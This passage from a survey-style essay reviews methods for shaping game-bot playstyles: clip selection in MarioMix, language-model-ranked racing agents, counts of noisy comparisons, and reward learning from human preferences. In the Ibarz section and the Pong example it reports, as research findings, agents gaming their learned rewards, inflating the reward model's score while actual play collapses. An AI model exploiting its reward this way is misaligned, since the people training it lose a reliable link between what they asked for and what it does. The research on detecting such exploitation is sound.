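In later work on the same game, *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) turned from choosing whole policies to correcting particular decisions. The user watches a bot play, pauses it when it does something wrong, and asks why it did that or why it did not do something else. The program responds with a template sentence naming the features of the situation, the action and the goal. The user then edits the sentence through drop-down menus, for example to specify that when an enemy is at a certain distance, Mario should jump right to kill it.

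The program turns the edited sentence into a small training exercise. It places the bot in situations that match the description, has it try the suggested action first, and rewards it only for reaching the stated goal. After three successes, it computes a new policy from the bot's experience and applies it to all matching situations. This takes about 5 to 30 seconds.

Thirteen students and staff members, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, used the tool to repair a bot that failed at three points in a level. Twelve got the bot to the end. The three repairs took 24.67 minutes on average, but participants spent between 30 and 190 minutes with the tool in total. The researchers also encouraged them to change the bot's playstyle, and one user taught it to kill enemies behind it. Eight participants said they could make every change they wanted. The others were limited by what the bot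 could perceive and by the short time span over which it planned.

Unlike MarioMix, this approach can create behaviour that no expert prepared. It also requires more of the user, who has to know which action she wants. Most participants stressed that it was important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that the approach is poorly suited to sweeping changes, because every correction adjusts an existing policy in a limited set of situations. A designer who wants a generally timid Mario would have to correct him repeatedly, whereas in MarioMix she might find him in the first pair of clips.

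The two methods could work well together, with clips for choosing a starting point and corrections for the details, but neither paper tests this. Both might still fail on the Koopa Troopa shell attack, because it involves two steps in a fixed order and the explanations cover only about two seconds of play.

The study also gives an idea of how much waiting a ready-made repertoire can save. The researchers tried to fix the same faults by writing new rewards. They made eight new bots, and computing a policy took between 3 and 7 hours on a laptop. Two of the bots fixed none of the faults, and the other six fixed two of the three. If MarioMix's eleven policies took as long each, the repertoire would need 33 to 77 hours of computing, which the designer would not have to wait for. This is the closest the two Mario studies come to a timed comparison, but it compares computing times, and the researchers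 wrote the rewards themselves.

### Leaving the comparisons to a model

When a repertoire is too large for a person to choose from directly, it has to be narrowed down first. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to do this. Their system produces driving agents for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* from a written instruction. In the main experiment, the instruction was to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

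A language model writes ten reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each of five. The vision-language model compares all ten pairs of agents using video and driving data, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. A person then sees only the top-ranked agent and comments on how it drives. The language model uses the comment to write the next set of reward functions.

Over four rounds, the system trained 20 agents and presented four of them for comment, one at a time, so the person never chose between agents. One of the researchers gave all the comments in the experiments. As in MarioMix, the person evaluates finished behaviour, but they respond in words instead of picking a clip.

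Ma and colleagues ran three versions of the system ten times each. They counted a final agent as valid if the time it spent touching other cars or off the track stayed within limits taken from GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with rewards that experts had designed by hand.

| Version | Agents trained per round | Source of the comments | Valid final agents | Better average placing than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
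| Full system | 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate | 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments made a large difference. If the first and third versions were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap of ten to three in the full system's favour less than once in 600 experiments. The benefit of choosing from five candidates is much less certain, because chance would produce a gap of ten to eight about one time in four. The best-supported human contribution here was therefore explaining what was wrong with a bot after watching it, which MarioMix doesn't let its users do.

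To check the vision-language model's judgements, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents without knowing which was which. Each person labelled 20 to 30 pairs from videos. They agreed with one another 78.54% of the time, and the model's choices matched theirs 74.14% of the time. When the model had only the videos and not the driving data, that figure fell to 62.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better.

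The people all judged against the same written goal and still disagreed on about one pair in five. Such disagreement is the reason to ask a particular person about a playstyle. A model that predicts the typical viewer's choice could remove hopeless candidates, but it could also remove one that the designer would have loved, and she would not find out because she sees only the winner.

The Gran Turismo system also suggests that avoiding fatigue doesn't require the fast cycles that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi associate with it. Fully training an agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues cut the training between rounds to a fifth of the usual length, but each round still takes about two days, even if all five agents train at the same time. In each round, the person only has to watch one agent and write one comment. Nobody measured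 tiredness here either, but four comments spread over more than a week are unlikely to exhaust anyone. The system would still be useless to a designer who needs a bot the same day.

Another way to save a person's effort is to choose which policies to ask about. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe each policy by a short list of meaningful attributes. Their method avoids showing policies that are worse than another on every attribute, because a choice with an obvious answer reveals little about what the person wants. They report policies that matched preferences better after fewer questions, but they tested the method on synthetic preference data, not with people.

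Such a filter can remove the playstyle a designer wants. Suppose a designer wants a bot that plays like a nervous beginner, and the filter treats more speed, more coins collected and more enemies defeated as better. That bot will be slow, miss most of the coins and run away from enemies. A skilled bot beats it on all three attributes, so the filter will remove it.

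## What a series of choices can tell a system

Each clip the designer picks narrows down which bot she wants. MarioMix has eleven policies and five level segments, so she is choosing among 11⁵ = 161,051 possible bots. If we treat her session as a search through these bots, we can calculate how many choices she needs and how often she will end up with the wrong one.

### Counting the comparisons

The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. Singling out one bot among 161,051 takes log₂(161,051) ≈ 17.3 bits, or about 3.5 bits per segment. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so any method that relies only on such choices needs at least 18 of them to guarantee finding the right bot.

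She will need many more comparisons if the tool has no information about how the policies relate to one another. Finding her favourite of eleven policies in one segment takes at least ten comparisons, because each of the other ten has to lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser. Ten are enough if she keeps the winner each time and compares it with a policy she has not yet seen. Five segments therefore take 50 comparisons.

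The gap between 18 and 50 exists because most of the information in each answer is about something she doesn't need. Suppose all eleven policies are equally likely to be her favourite, and she prefers the cautious one to the fast one. This rules out the fast policy and raises the cautious policy's chance from 1 in 11 to 2 in 11, but leaves each of the other nine at 1 in 11. Her answer provides only 0.18 bits about which policy is her favourite.

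An answer is more useful if it is also evidence against policies she has not watched. Suppose the eleven policies run from the most cautious (1) to the most reckless (11), and she likes a policy less the further it is from her ideal. If she prefers policy 5 to policy 6, the tool can discard policies 6 to 11. Four such questions are enough to find her favourite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* that an ordering still reduces the number of comparisons needed when some answers are wrong. Finding the best of K items takes a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to K, while the number needed to locate a position in an ordered list grows only with log K.

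Playstyles vary in more than one way, so a single line is too simple. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) covers items that can be placed in a space with d dimensions, where a person's ranking follows distance. Roughly d × log n well-chosen comparisons then reveal the whole ranking of n items, whereas a program that picks pairs at random needs to compare almost every pair. MarioMix's rewards vary four traits, so d might be about 4. With eleven policies, 4 × log₂(11) is about 14, which is no better than ten comparisons. With 1,000 policies, the same rough formula gives 40 instead of 999. A good similarity measure is therefore a convenience for the current MarioMix, but a much larger set of policies would need one.

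*Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser, 2019) reports simulated searches of this kind in which about 10% of answers were wrong. The method that needed the fewest questions averaged 4.9 for 50 items and 6.47 for 100. These figures understate how many questions a real search would need, because counting stopped as soon as the true target became the program's best guess, which a real program cannot detect. Identifying one of 50 items with certainty takes 5.6 bits, and 4.9 answers cannot provide that many.

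They also tested a search with people, using photographs of 513 film actors. In each round, a user saw four faces and clicked on the one most like the actor they had in mind. The program had no description of the faces and learned which ones looked alike from earlier users' clicks. Five people then searched for randomly assigned actors. Picking faces at random would have taken about 64 rounds on average. Once the program had learned from about 10,000 comparisons, a search took around two minutes, at roughly five seconds per answer. A tool like MarioMix could also learn from clicks which policies look alike to designers, instead of relying on counts of actions and states. But it would need thousands of answers first, and the playstyle a designer has in mind may not be in the repertoire, whereas the actors' faces were always in the collection.

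A demonstration can save even more questions. If the designer plays a segment and MarioMix correctly narrows eleven policies to two, her play has provided log₂(11/2) ≈ 2.5 bits, and a single comparison decides between the remaining two. The saving depends on how often her favourite is one of those two, which nobody has measured.

She can also save effort by settling for a policy that is good enough instead of looking for her favourite. If she watches policies in random order and stops at the first one that satisfies her, she will watch 12/(k + 1) clips on average, where k is the number of policies that would satisfy her. That is six clips if one policy would satisfy her, and three if three would. The two developers who tested MarioMix seem to have worked this way, since they kept looking only when they disliked what they saw.

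### When some answers are wrong

These counts assume that the designer always picks the clip she truly prefers. Suppose instead that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, whichever two clips she is comparing. An answer then provides at most 1 − H(p) bits, where p is the chance of an error and

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1, this is 0.53 bits, so the minimum for a five-segment bot rises from 18 choices to 33.

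If she keeps the winner of each comparison, her favourite has to win every comparison it enters. It enters only one if it comes last in the order, but ten if it is in the opening pair. In a random order, all eleven positions are equally likely, so the chance that it survives is

(0.9¹ + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) / 11 ≈ 0.56.

The last term appears twice because there are two policies in the opening pair.

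A knockout, arranged like a tennis tournament, uses the same ten comparisons more effectively. Six policies play in a first round of three comparisons, while the other five go straight to the second round. Eight policies remain, and seven more comparisons produce a winner. Her favourite has to win four times if it starts in the first round and three times if it doesn't, which gives

(6 × 0.9⁴ + 5 × 0.9³) / 11 ≈ 0.69.

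The knockout does better because no policy has to survive more than four comparisons.

She could also answer each question three times and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. She can skip the third answer when the first two agree, so each question takes 2.18 answers on average.

| Method | Answers per segment | Favourite found in one segment | Favourite found in all five |
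|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the winner | 10 | 56% | 6% |
| Knockout | 10 | 69% | 16% |
| Keep the winner, best of three | 21.8 | 85% | 44% |
| Knockout, best of three | 21.8 | 90% | 60% |

If she watches two 5.2-second clips side by side for each answer, a five-segment level would take her a little over four minutes without repeats and about nine and a half with them. Repeating only the semi-finals and the final is faster than repeating every round. It takes 13.5 answers per segment on average and finds her favourite 80% of the time. Repeats are most efficient in the late rounds, when few comparisons are left and her favourite, if it has survived, is in one of them.

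For a sense of how the cost grows, *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023), by the same team of Zhu, Wang and colleagues, gives the expected number of comparisons needed to find the best of n items as approximately

n × ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) × ln((1 − p)/p)],

where δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with the wrong item. The formula becomes accurate only as δ gets very small, so for eleven policies it is just a guide. With p = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in δ costs about 14 more comparisons. With p = 0.2 it costs about 30, and with p = 0.4, where her answers are barely better than guesses, more than 300.

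This assumes that errors are independent, but they often are not. If the cautious policy gets hit in its clip, the designer may reject it each time she sees that clip, and asking her three times will only confirm the mistake. Her time would be better spent on a new clip of the same policy from a different starting position.

The calculation is also too pessimistic because it treats every error as equally serious. People are more likely to confuse two policies that look alike, and picking the second-best of two nearly identical policies does little harm. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, therefore look for an item within a margin ε of the best. For n items, their modified knockout needs a number of comparisons proportional to n/ε², so doubling the margin cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter. The table's 16% chance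 of getting all five favourites understates how well the method works for a designer who would be happy with several near misses.

### When the right policy is missing

No series of choices can produce a behaviour that none of the candidates shows. Suppose the designer would give her ideal bot 10 out of 10, the best policy in the repertoire 6, and the one she picks 5. Better choices could gain her one point, but the other four depend on which policies the expert prepared.

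Her choices also don't show that those four points are missing. If she would rate three policies 8, 5 and 2, she makes the same choices as a designer who would rate them 4, 1 and −2. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make this point about language models, which developers often train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Bradley–Terry, the usual statistical model of such choices, determines the scores only up to an unknown constant added to all of them. It can therefore rank the candidates, but it can't show whether the top one is good or only the least bad.

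Their remedy is to let people reject all the candidates, and to give rejection a score of zero. The probability of choosing candidate i is then

P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + …),

where Rᵢ is the candidate's score and the 1 stands for rejection. It follows that Rᵢ = ln(P(i)/P(reject)), so a candidate has a positive score if people choose it more often than they reject the whole set. Here is an invented example with two groups of designers, each comparing a cautious clip and a fast one:

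| | Choose cautious | Choose fast | Reject both | Score of cautious | Score of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.69 | −1.10 |
| Second group | 18% | 3% | 79% | −1.48 | −3.27 |

Both groups prefer the cautious clip by six to one, so their answers would look the same without the option to reject. With that option, their answers show that the first group accepts the cautious policy and the second needs something new.

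In Rho and Lee's experiments, a standard system generated several texts and selected the one that a model trained on comparisons rated highest. It selected an unacceptable text more than twice as often with 32 candidates as with 1. A system that used the option to reject made 70% fewer such errors. These results matter most for game tools in which a model narrows the candidates before a person sees them. In MarioMix, the designer watches the clips herself and can already refuse both by pressing "more" or leaving the segment marked "no behavior selected". But MarioMix doesn't use a refusal as evidence that the repertoire is inadequate.

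A "none of these" button would also need a clear definition. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements of language-model answers, people choose "Neither response is valid" only for egregious failures and pick a winner if both answers are merely imperfect. A designer following that rule would have to choose between two playable bots even if neither resembled what she wanted. For playstyles, a more useful definition is that she would not be willing to use any of the bots shown.

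Rejecting both clips is also different from finding them equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people must pick a winner even when they have no preference, a system trained on their answers will misjudge how strong their preferences are. A tool that learns from choices would therefore benefit from letting people either reject both clips or call a tie. MarioMix has less use for a tie button, because a designer who likes two policies equally can assign either.

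Even a well-defined rejection shows only that the policy a user wants is missing. A user who rejects all eleven policies knows that she needs an expert's help, but the expert still has to find out from her what the new policy should do.

### Mixing the policies that exist

MarioMix already mixes policies by assigning one to each segment. Shorter segments would allow finer mixtures, but ten segments would require 100 unaided comparisons instead of 50.

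A bot could also switch policies based on something other than place. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's general framework leaves open when a policy becomes active, and they suggest that a fighting-game bot could change policies according to its health. In a platform game, a designer could assign one policy for when an enemy is near and another for when the path is clear. Eleven policies would give 11² = 121 combinations, including a bot that avoids enemies like the most timid policy and otherwise runs like the fastest, which none of the eleven might do on its own. The designer would also need to choose only once, since a rule based on enemies applies to any level.

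This kind of mixture separates traits that matter at different moments, but it can't combine traits that matter at the same moment. If a coin lies next to an enemy, only one policy is active, and its reward determines whether Mario goes for the coin. Mixing also can't supply a skill that no policy has.

### Producing more policies automatically

Another way to fill gaps is to generate many more policies without writing a reward for each. In *Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*, Ingram, van Alten and colleagues (2023) start from recordings of play. A neural network compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, and a clustering program groups recordings with similar lists. The researchers then rank the recordings in each group by performance and train one policy per group to imitate the best ones. They can lower the performance threshold to include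 weaker play. The designer who wants a bot that plays like a nervous beginner could therefore train it on recordings of real beginners.

The method was tested on a simple grid game with four playstyles created for the test, so the correct groups were known. The rewards earned in the grouped recordings suggest that the clustering put roughly three quarters of them in the right group. Each policy predicted the next move best in its own group, with 57% to 69% accuracy, compared with 33% to 57% in the other groups. The policies had therefore learned different styles, though the styles were not very clearly separated.

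For *Super Mario Bros.*, the researchers had 74 recordings of human play. They described each moment by running totals of jumps, kills, coins and deaths, but left out the positions of enemies and gaps. A policy that responds only to those totals could hardly get Mario through a level. In all three games they tested, they also measured accuracy by giving the policy the correct situation before each prediction, so early mistakes could not build up as they would in a clip shown to a designer. They ran no user study, so it is unclear whether people would recognise the styles.

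Other methods create variety by changing what an agent is trying to achieve. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes test bots that move through different goals as they play. It also covers a method that trains on paths earlier bots have taken and adjusts the reward to encourage new ones. This method adds policies to a repertoire because they differ from those already in it, which doesn't guarantee that they are useful.

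Newer systems can take a description of a character as input. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) presents a single policy that changes its behaviour according to a persona, so the repertoire no longer has a fixed size. In one test setting, the researchers used 240 personas for training and held back 60. The held-back personas combined familiar personality types with four occupations that were absent from training, such as chef and professor. This tests new combinations more than wholly new characters, and it took place on a six-by-six grid where agents do everyday activities like working and eating.

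Writing a new persona can be enough to change how an agent built on a language model plays. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), two agents with different personas took different routes through a game and completed different quests on the way to finishing it. The researchers do not claim that such agents faithfully imitate human players. This variety may be enough for a designer who wants to find neglected parts of a game, but it isn't enough for one who wants to know where real beginners get stuck.

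Having many policies creates a new problem, because someone has to search through them. The table shows how long the search takes for a single level segment, assuming each comparison takes 5.2 seconds to watch. The last column assumes a perfect similarity measure and no wrong answers.

| Policies | Unaided comparisons | Watching time | Knockout success with 10% errors | Comparisons if each halves the field |
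|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 52 seconds | 69% | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 5.5 minutes | 53% | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 89 minutes | 35% | 10 |

One solution is to select a small, varied set before the designer sees anything. For example, *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) used a language model to rate 175,000 written personas on several features, then used a program to search for the 50 whose ratings were most spread out, as measured by the product of the variances.

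This approach has two weaknesses for choosing playstyles. It measures variety in the descriptions, but two characters with different descriptions may play alike. It also favours extremes, because the variance of a rating is greatest when half the set is at each end of the scale. A designer looking for a mildly cautious bot might be offered only very timid and very reckless ones. Selecting on scores would not work either. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that two agents can reach the same score, one through reckless play and the other through careful play. A useful selection method would compare what the bots do and include some moderate ones.

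### Whether preferences are found or formed

The developers who tested MarioMix came across playstyles they had not previously considered suitable for testing. If people partly work out what they want while watching, the clips influence their preferences as well as revealing them. The search calculations do not account for this, because they assume that the designer has a favourite before she starts and that the tool only has to find it.

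*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a long line of research in psychology and economics in which people seem to assemble preferences when asked, rather than look them up. In one classic experiment, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two numbers meant the same thing. People's preferences can also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. None of this research concerns gameplay clips, but it gives reason to expect similar effects. For example, a moderately slow bot might look sensibly careful next to a reckless one but sluggish next to a brisk one.

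Choosing can change what people like. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often value an option more after picking it and the rejected option less, particularly if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A designer who has only a vague idea of what she wants from her test bot has this kind of preference. If she picks the cautious policy in the first segment, she may favour it in the second partly because she picked it before. This also weakens the case for asking the same question three times. Her second answer may agree with her first because the first one changed her mind, and the agreement would then make her initial preference look more certain than it was.

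The developers may instead have discovered a new means to a goal they already had. Kanwal and Tran distinguish goals from the means people use to reach them, and note that people often keep a goal while changing the means. The developers wanted bots that would test their levels well, and seeing an unfamiliar playstyle may have taught them that it would serve this purpose, which is a good reason to change their minds. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's description fits this explanation better than the idea that the tool gave the developers new goals, although two people's comments cannot settle the question.

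An experiment could separate the effect of learning from the effect of clip order. Researchers could show two groups of designers the same eleven policies, starting one group with cautious bots and the other with fast ones, and let everyone watch all of them before choosing. Both groups would then have the same information, so if their choices still differed according to what they saw first, the order would have shaped their preferences, and MarioMix's random opening pair would be affecting the finished bots.

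## Experiments that train an agent from clip comparisons

So far, the designer has only chosen among policies that already exist. If she rejects them all, she has to wait for an expert to write another reward. In other systems, she still picks between two clips, but the program fits a reward model to her choices and then trains a new policy to maximise the predicted reward, so the finished bot can play in a way that none of her clips showed.

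### From choices to a reward

A reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's score S. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

P(1 over 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

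The program fits the reward model by making the person's actual answers as probable as it can, which means minimising the loss

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1) ],

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she calls a tie, both are 0.5.

In an invented example, a cautious clip and a fast clip each last four steps. The reward model initially scores the cautious clip 0.8 and the fast clip 1.3, so it predicts a 38% chance that the designer will pick the cautious one. She picks it, and the loss is −ln(0.38) = 0.97. The program then raises the reward of every step in the cautious clip and lowers the reward of every step in the fast clip, in proportion to how unexpected her answer was (1 − 0.38 = 0.62). With a step size of 0.1, each step's reward changes by 0.062. Both clips now score about 1.05, the predicted chance is 50% and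 the loss is 0.69.

The reward model is usually a neural network, so this adjustment also changes the rewards for similar moments elsewhere in the game. A few hundred answers can therefore help train a bot on millions of moments that nobody has judged.

The example also shows a weakness, because every step in the cautious clip gained the same amount, although the designer may have liked only the moment when Mario waited for the turtle. If he then stood still on empty ground, those steps gained just as much. Further comparisons can separate waiting for the turtle from standing still only if some clips contain one without the other. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons determine the order of clips but not a unique reward for each step. In its method, people record a reason with each choice, and the reward model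 learns to predict the reason as well. A designer could then mark "avoids enemies", which adds some of the information that a choice alone leaves out.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Research in this area usually starts from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Three processes run at the same time in its system: the agent plays and learns from the current reward model, the program sends a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play to compare, and the reward model updates on all the answers so far. The person therefore judges better play as the agent improves.

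Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the assumed error rate on obvious pairs is 5%. If the designer misclicks on a pair whose scores differ by 8, this allowance means her mistake adds 3 to the loss instead of 8, so it distorts the reward model less.

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared clips for between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. For two of these tasks, a researcher compared the clips instead of contractors.

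Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially in most games, but the *Q\*bert* agent never learned to beat the first level. The researchers also tried synthetic labels, which come from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers often worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. But in the racing game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own reward, because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards overtaking. The researchers ran each experiment with human answers only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

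The tests more relevant to a designer involved behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. With about 1,300 comparisons, an *Enduro* agent learned to drive level with other cars for much of the time. This is the closest result to a playstyle, since drivers in *Enduro* normally try to pass other cars. But the researchers made all these comparisons themselves and judged the results from videos, so the tests showed that people who understand the method can use it to create behaviour they have in mind, not that a game designer could.

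They also found that the timing of the answers matters. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using synthetic labels, the *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Early clips show only how the agent plays before it has learned much. If the designer's early clips all end at the first turtle, her answers can teach the reward model about turtles but nothing about the finish, so once the bot gets past the turtles, it is maximising a reward that is mostly guesswork.

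So the designer would have to keep coming back to answer questions during training, which took about a day for an Atari agent, although she would face fewer as it went on. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

### Adding demonstrations

A bot that starts by pressing buttons at random may never produce a clip worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this by having the agent imitate an expert game tester's recorded play before learning from comparisons. In some experiments, they also paired the agent's early clips with the expert's and automatically marked the expert's as better, which added comparisons that no person had to judge.

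Combining demonstrations with clip comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Comparisons alone produced no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where an agent must explore a lot before scoring. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. This suggests a way to teach a bot the Koopa Troopa shell attack that one MarioMix user wanted. A few demonstrations could introduce the attack into the bot's early play, and the designer could then prefer clips that contain it.

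Demonstrations can also pass on an expert's weaknesses. In *Enduro*, where the expert played relatively poorly, they made the agent worse. In *Breakout*, the extra comparisons hurt the agent's performance because the demonstrations didn't include the useful tactic of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

Most of the answers in these experiments were synthetic. When contractors answered instead, agents did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One cause was that contractors seemed to prefer clips of the agent exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then gave points for those moments, and the agent repeated them without making further progress. A designer could easily make the same mistake by favouring clips where Mario approaches the first gap, because he is finally heading the right way. Mario may then learn to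 hover at its edge.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors also penalised the agent for dying, although the game's score does not. This was an error as measured by the score, but a designer might want a careful bot. Measuring success in game points can therefore make a faithfully learned preference look like a failure.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when people stop comparing clips. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while its actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. They saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models. While people keep comparing clips, a new exploit soon appears in the clips and they can reject it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that sampling-based controllers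 also exploit rewards learned from human preferences.

### Adding style to a competent bot

Designers usually care more about how a bot plays a level than about teaching it to finish. In *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021), an engineer first trains the agent to do the task. The designer then compares short clips of the agent playing, and these choices train a separate style reward. This lets the designer try several styles without repeating the basic training.

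In the researchers' test, the dot that had scraped along walls learned a more central path from 50 comparisons. This is far fewer than the backflip needed, but steering a dot around two walls is a much simpler problem, and Microsoft Research expects harder games and subtler styles to need more. Microsoft doesn't say whether a person or a program made the 50 comparisons. The researchers measured style by the dot's average distance from the nearest wall, the same measure that had failed as a hand-written reward.

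At first, the style reward overwhelmed the task reward and the agent stopped doing its job. The researchers responded with potential-based reward shaping, which pays the agent for changes in style:

total reward = task reward + style reward now − style reward one step earlier.

Suppose a position near the wall has a style reward of 0.2 and a central one has 0.8. The agent gains 0.6 by moving to the centre and loses 0.6 by moving back, so going back and forth gains nothing overall. Staying in the centre gains nothing further, which removes the incentive to sit there and ignore the goal.

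However, the same cancellation makes it hard to see how the method can produce a lasting style. Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the style reward at the end minus the one at the start. Discounting aside, a central path and a wall-scraping path between the same two points earn the same total style reward. The technique guarantees that the best policy for the task stays the best, so a fully trained agent gains nothing by giving up speed for style. Aytemiz and colleagues write that shaping makes the resulting behaviour easier to reach but doesn't change it. Their agent did move away from the walls, perhaps because its training stopped before it reached the best policy, but they do not explain the apparent conflict.

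The guarantee is more clearly useful when the source of the extra reward is unreliable. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) has a vision-language model compare pairs of images from an agent's attempts, using a written description of the goal, and uses the comparisons to guide learning through potential-based shaping. In principle, bad comparisons can then slow the agent down but cannot change which policy is best.

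Microsoft's other remedy lets the designer set a minimum task score. The weight on style is highest at the agent's starting score and falls in a straight line to zero at the minimum. For example, if the agent starts at 150 and the minimum is 110, a score of 130 gives style half its maximum weight. The agent stayed by the walls when the minimum was 150, because it could not give up any speed, and moved further from them when the minimum was lower. A designer could use this control to ask for the most cautious Mario who still finishes within 40 seconds. It would be easier to set than the style weights of Capobianco and colleagues, because the designer would decide in advance how much performance she is willing to lose.

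### Steering a bot that learned from human play

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a commercial game, *Bleeding Edge*. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three jump pads, which launch them onto different parts of the main map. The aim was to make a bot choose one particular pad every time.

Training followed the stages that developers use for chatbots. The bot first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play, using only screen images. It reached a jump pad in 56% of attempts. After further training on 300 good runs, 100 to each of the three pads, it reached one in 89% of attempts and divided its visits fairly evenly among them. Jelley and colleagues then recorded new runs by this bot, compared them in pairs, fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to train the bot further.

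A program, rather than a person, made the comparisons. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another, and those above runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked faster runs higher. The labels therefore followed a simple rule without errors or inconsistencies. The experiment tests whether a reward model can convey a clear preference to a bot in a complex game, but not how well people can express one.

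With about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted the program's choice in new pairs more than 90% of the time, but only when it used what the bot had already learned about the game's images. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many pairs in under an hour. Fewer comparisons might be enough, because the experiment compared every pair within a set of runs. Fifteen runs make 105 pairs, but a person who judged consistently could rank the runs with little more than 40 well-chosen comparisons.

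The bot took longer to learn to act on the preference, needing about a day of play to reach the left pad consistently. The right pad looked equally easy to reach, but after a day the bot was reaching it only about 40% of the time. This was because only 1% of its earlier successful runs to the right pad had started on the right-hand side of the island, so from there it hardly ever did anything the reward model could reward. The researchers had the bot imitate the top fifth of its recorded runs, as rated by the reward model, before letting it play again. It then learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same day.

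Two of a designer's requests can therefore sound equally simple but take very different amounts of training, depending on what the bot already does. The designer also needs a bot to start from, and few small studios have a year's worth of recorded play to train one. If a game runs only in real time, a day's worth of training play takes a full day.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have involved more people in training game agents. In *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs of clips from each of five Atari games, for a total of 750 comparisons per game. In every game, agents trained with its method scored higher than those trained with four other methods. Their average score in *Breakout* was 257 points, compared with 154 for the next best method.

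Part of the gain comes from choosing comparisons that could change which policy is best, as OPRIDE does. An uncertain reward model could learn something from asking whether Mario should fall into a gap while running or while jumping, but the answer wouldn't help a bot that should avoid the gap altogether. On simulated robot tasks with synthetic labels, most of OPRIDE's improvement came within the first 20 or 30 answers.

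These agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded play, which seems to contradict the finding that answers must continue throughout training. The difference is that OPRIDE gives less weight to future rewards that its data doesn't support. It reduces the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of moments where its estimates of future reward vary most. Training was also quick, taking about an hour on one graphics card for the robot tasks. But OPRIDE measured success in game points, so it shows only that people can teach agents to play well, and doesn't show whether they can teach them a playstyle.

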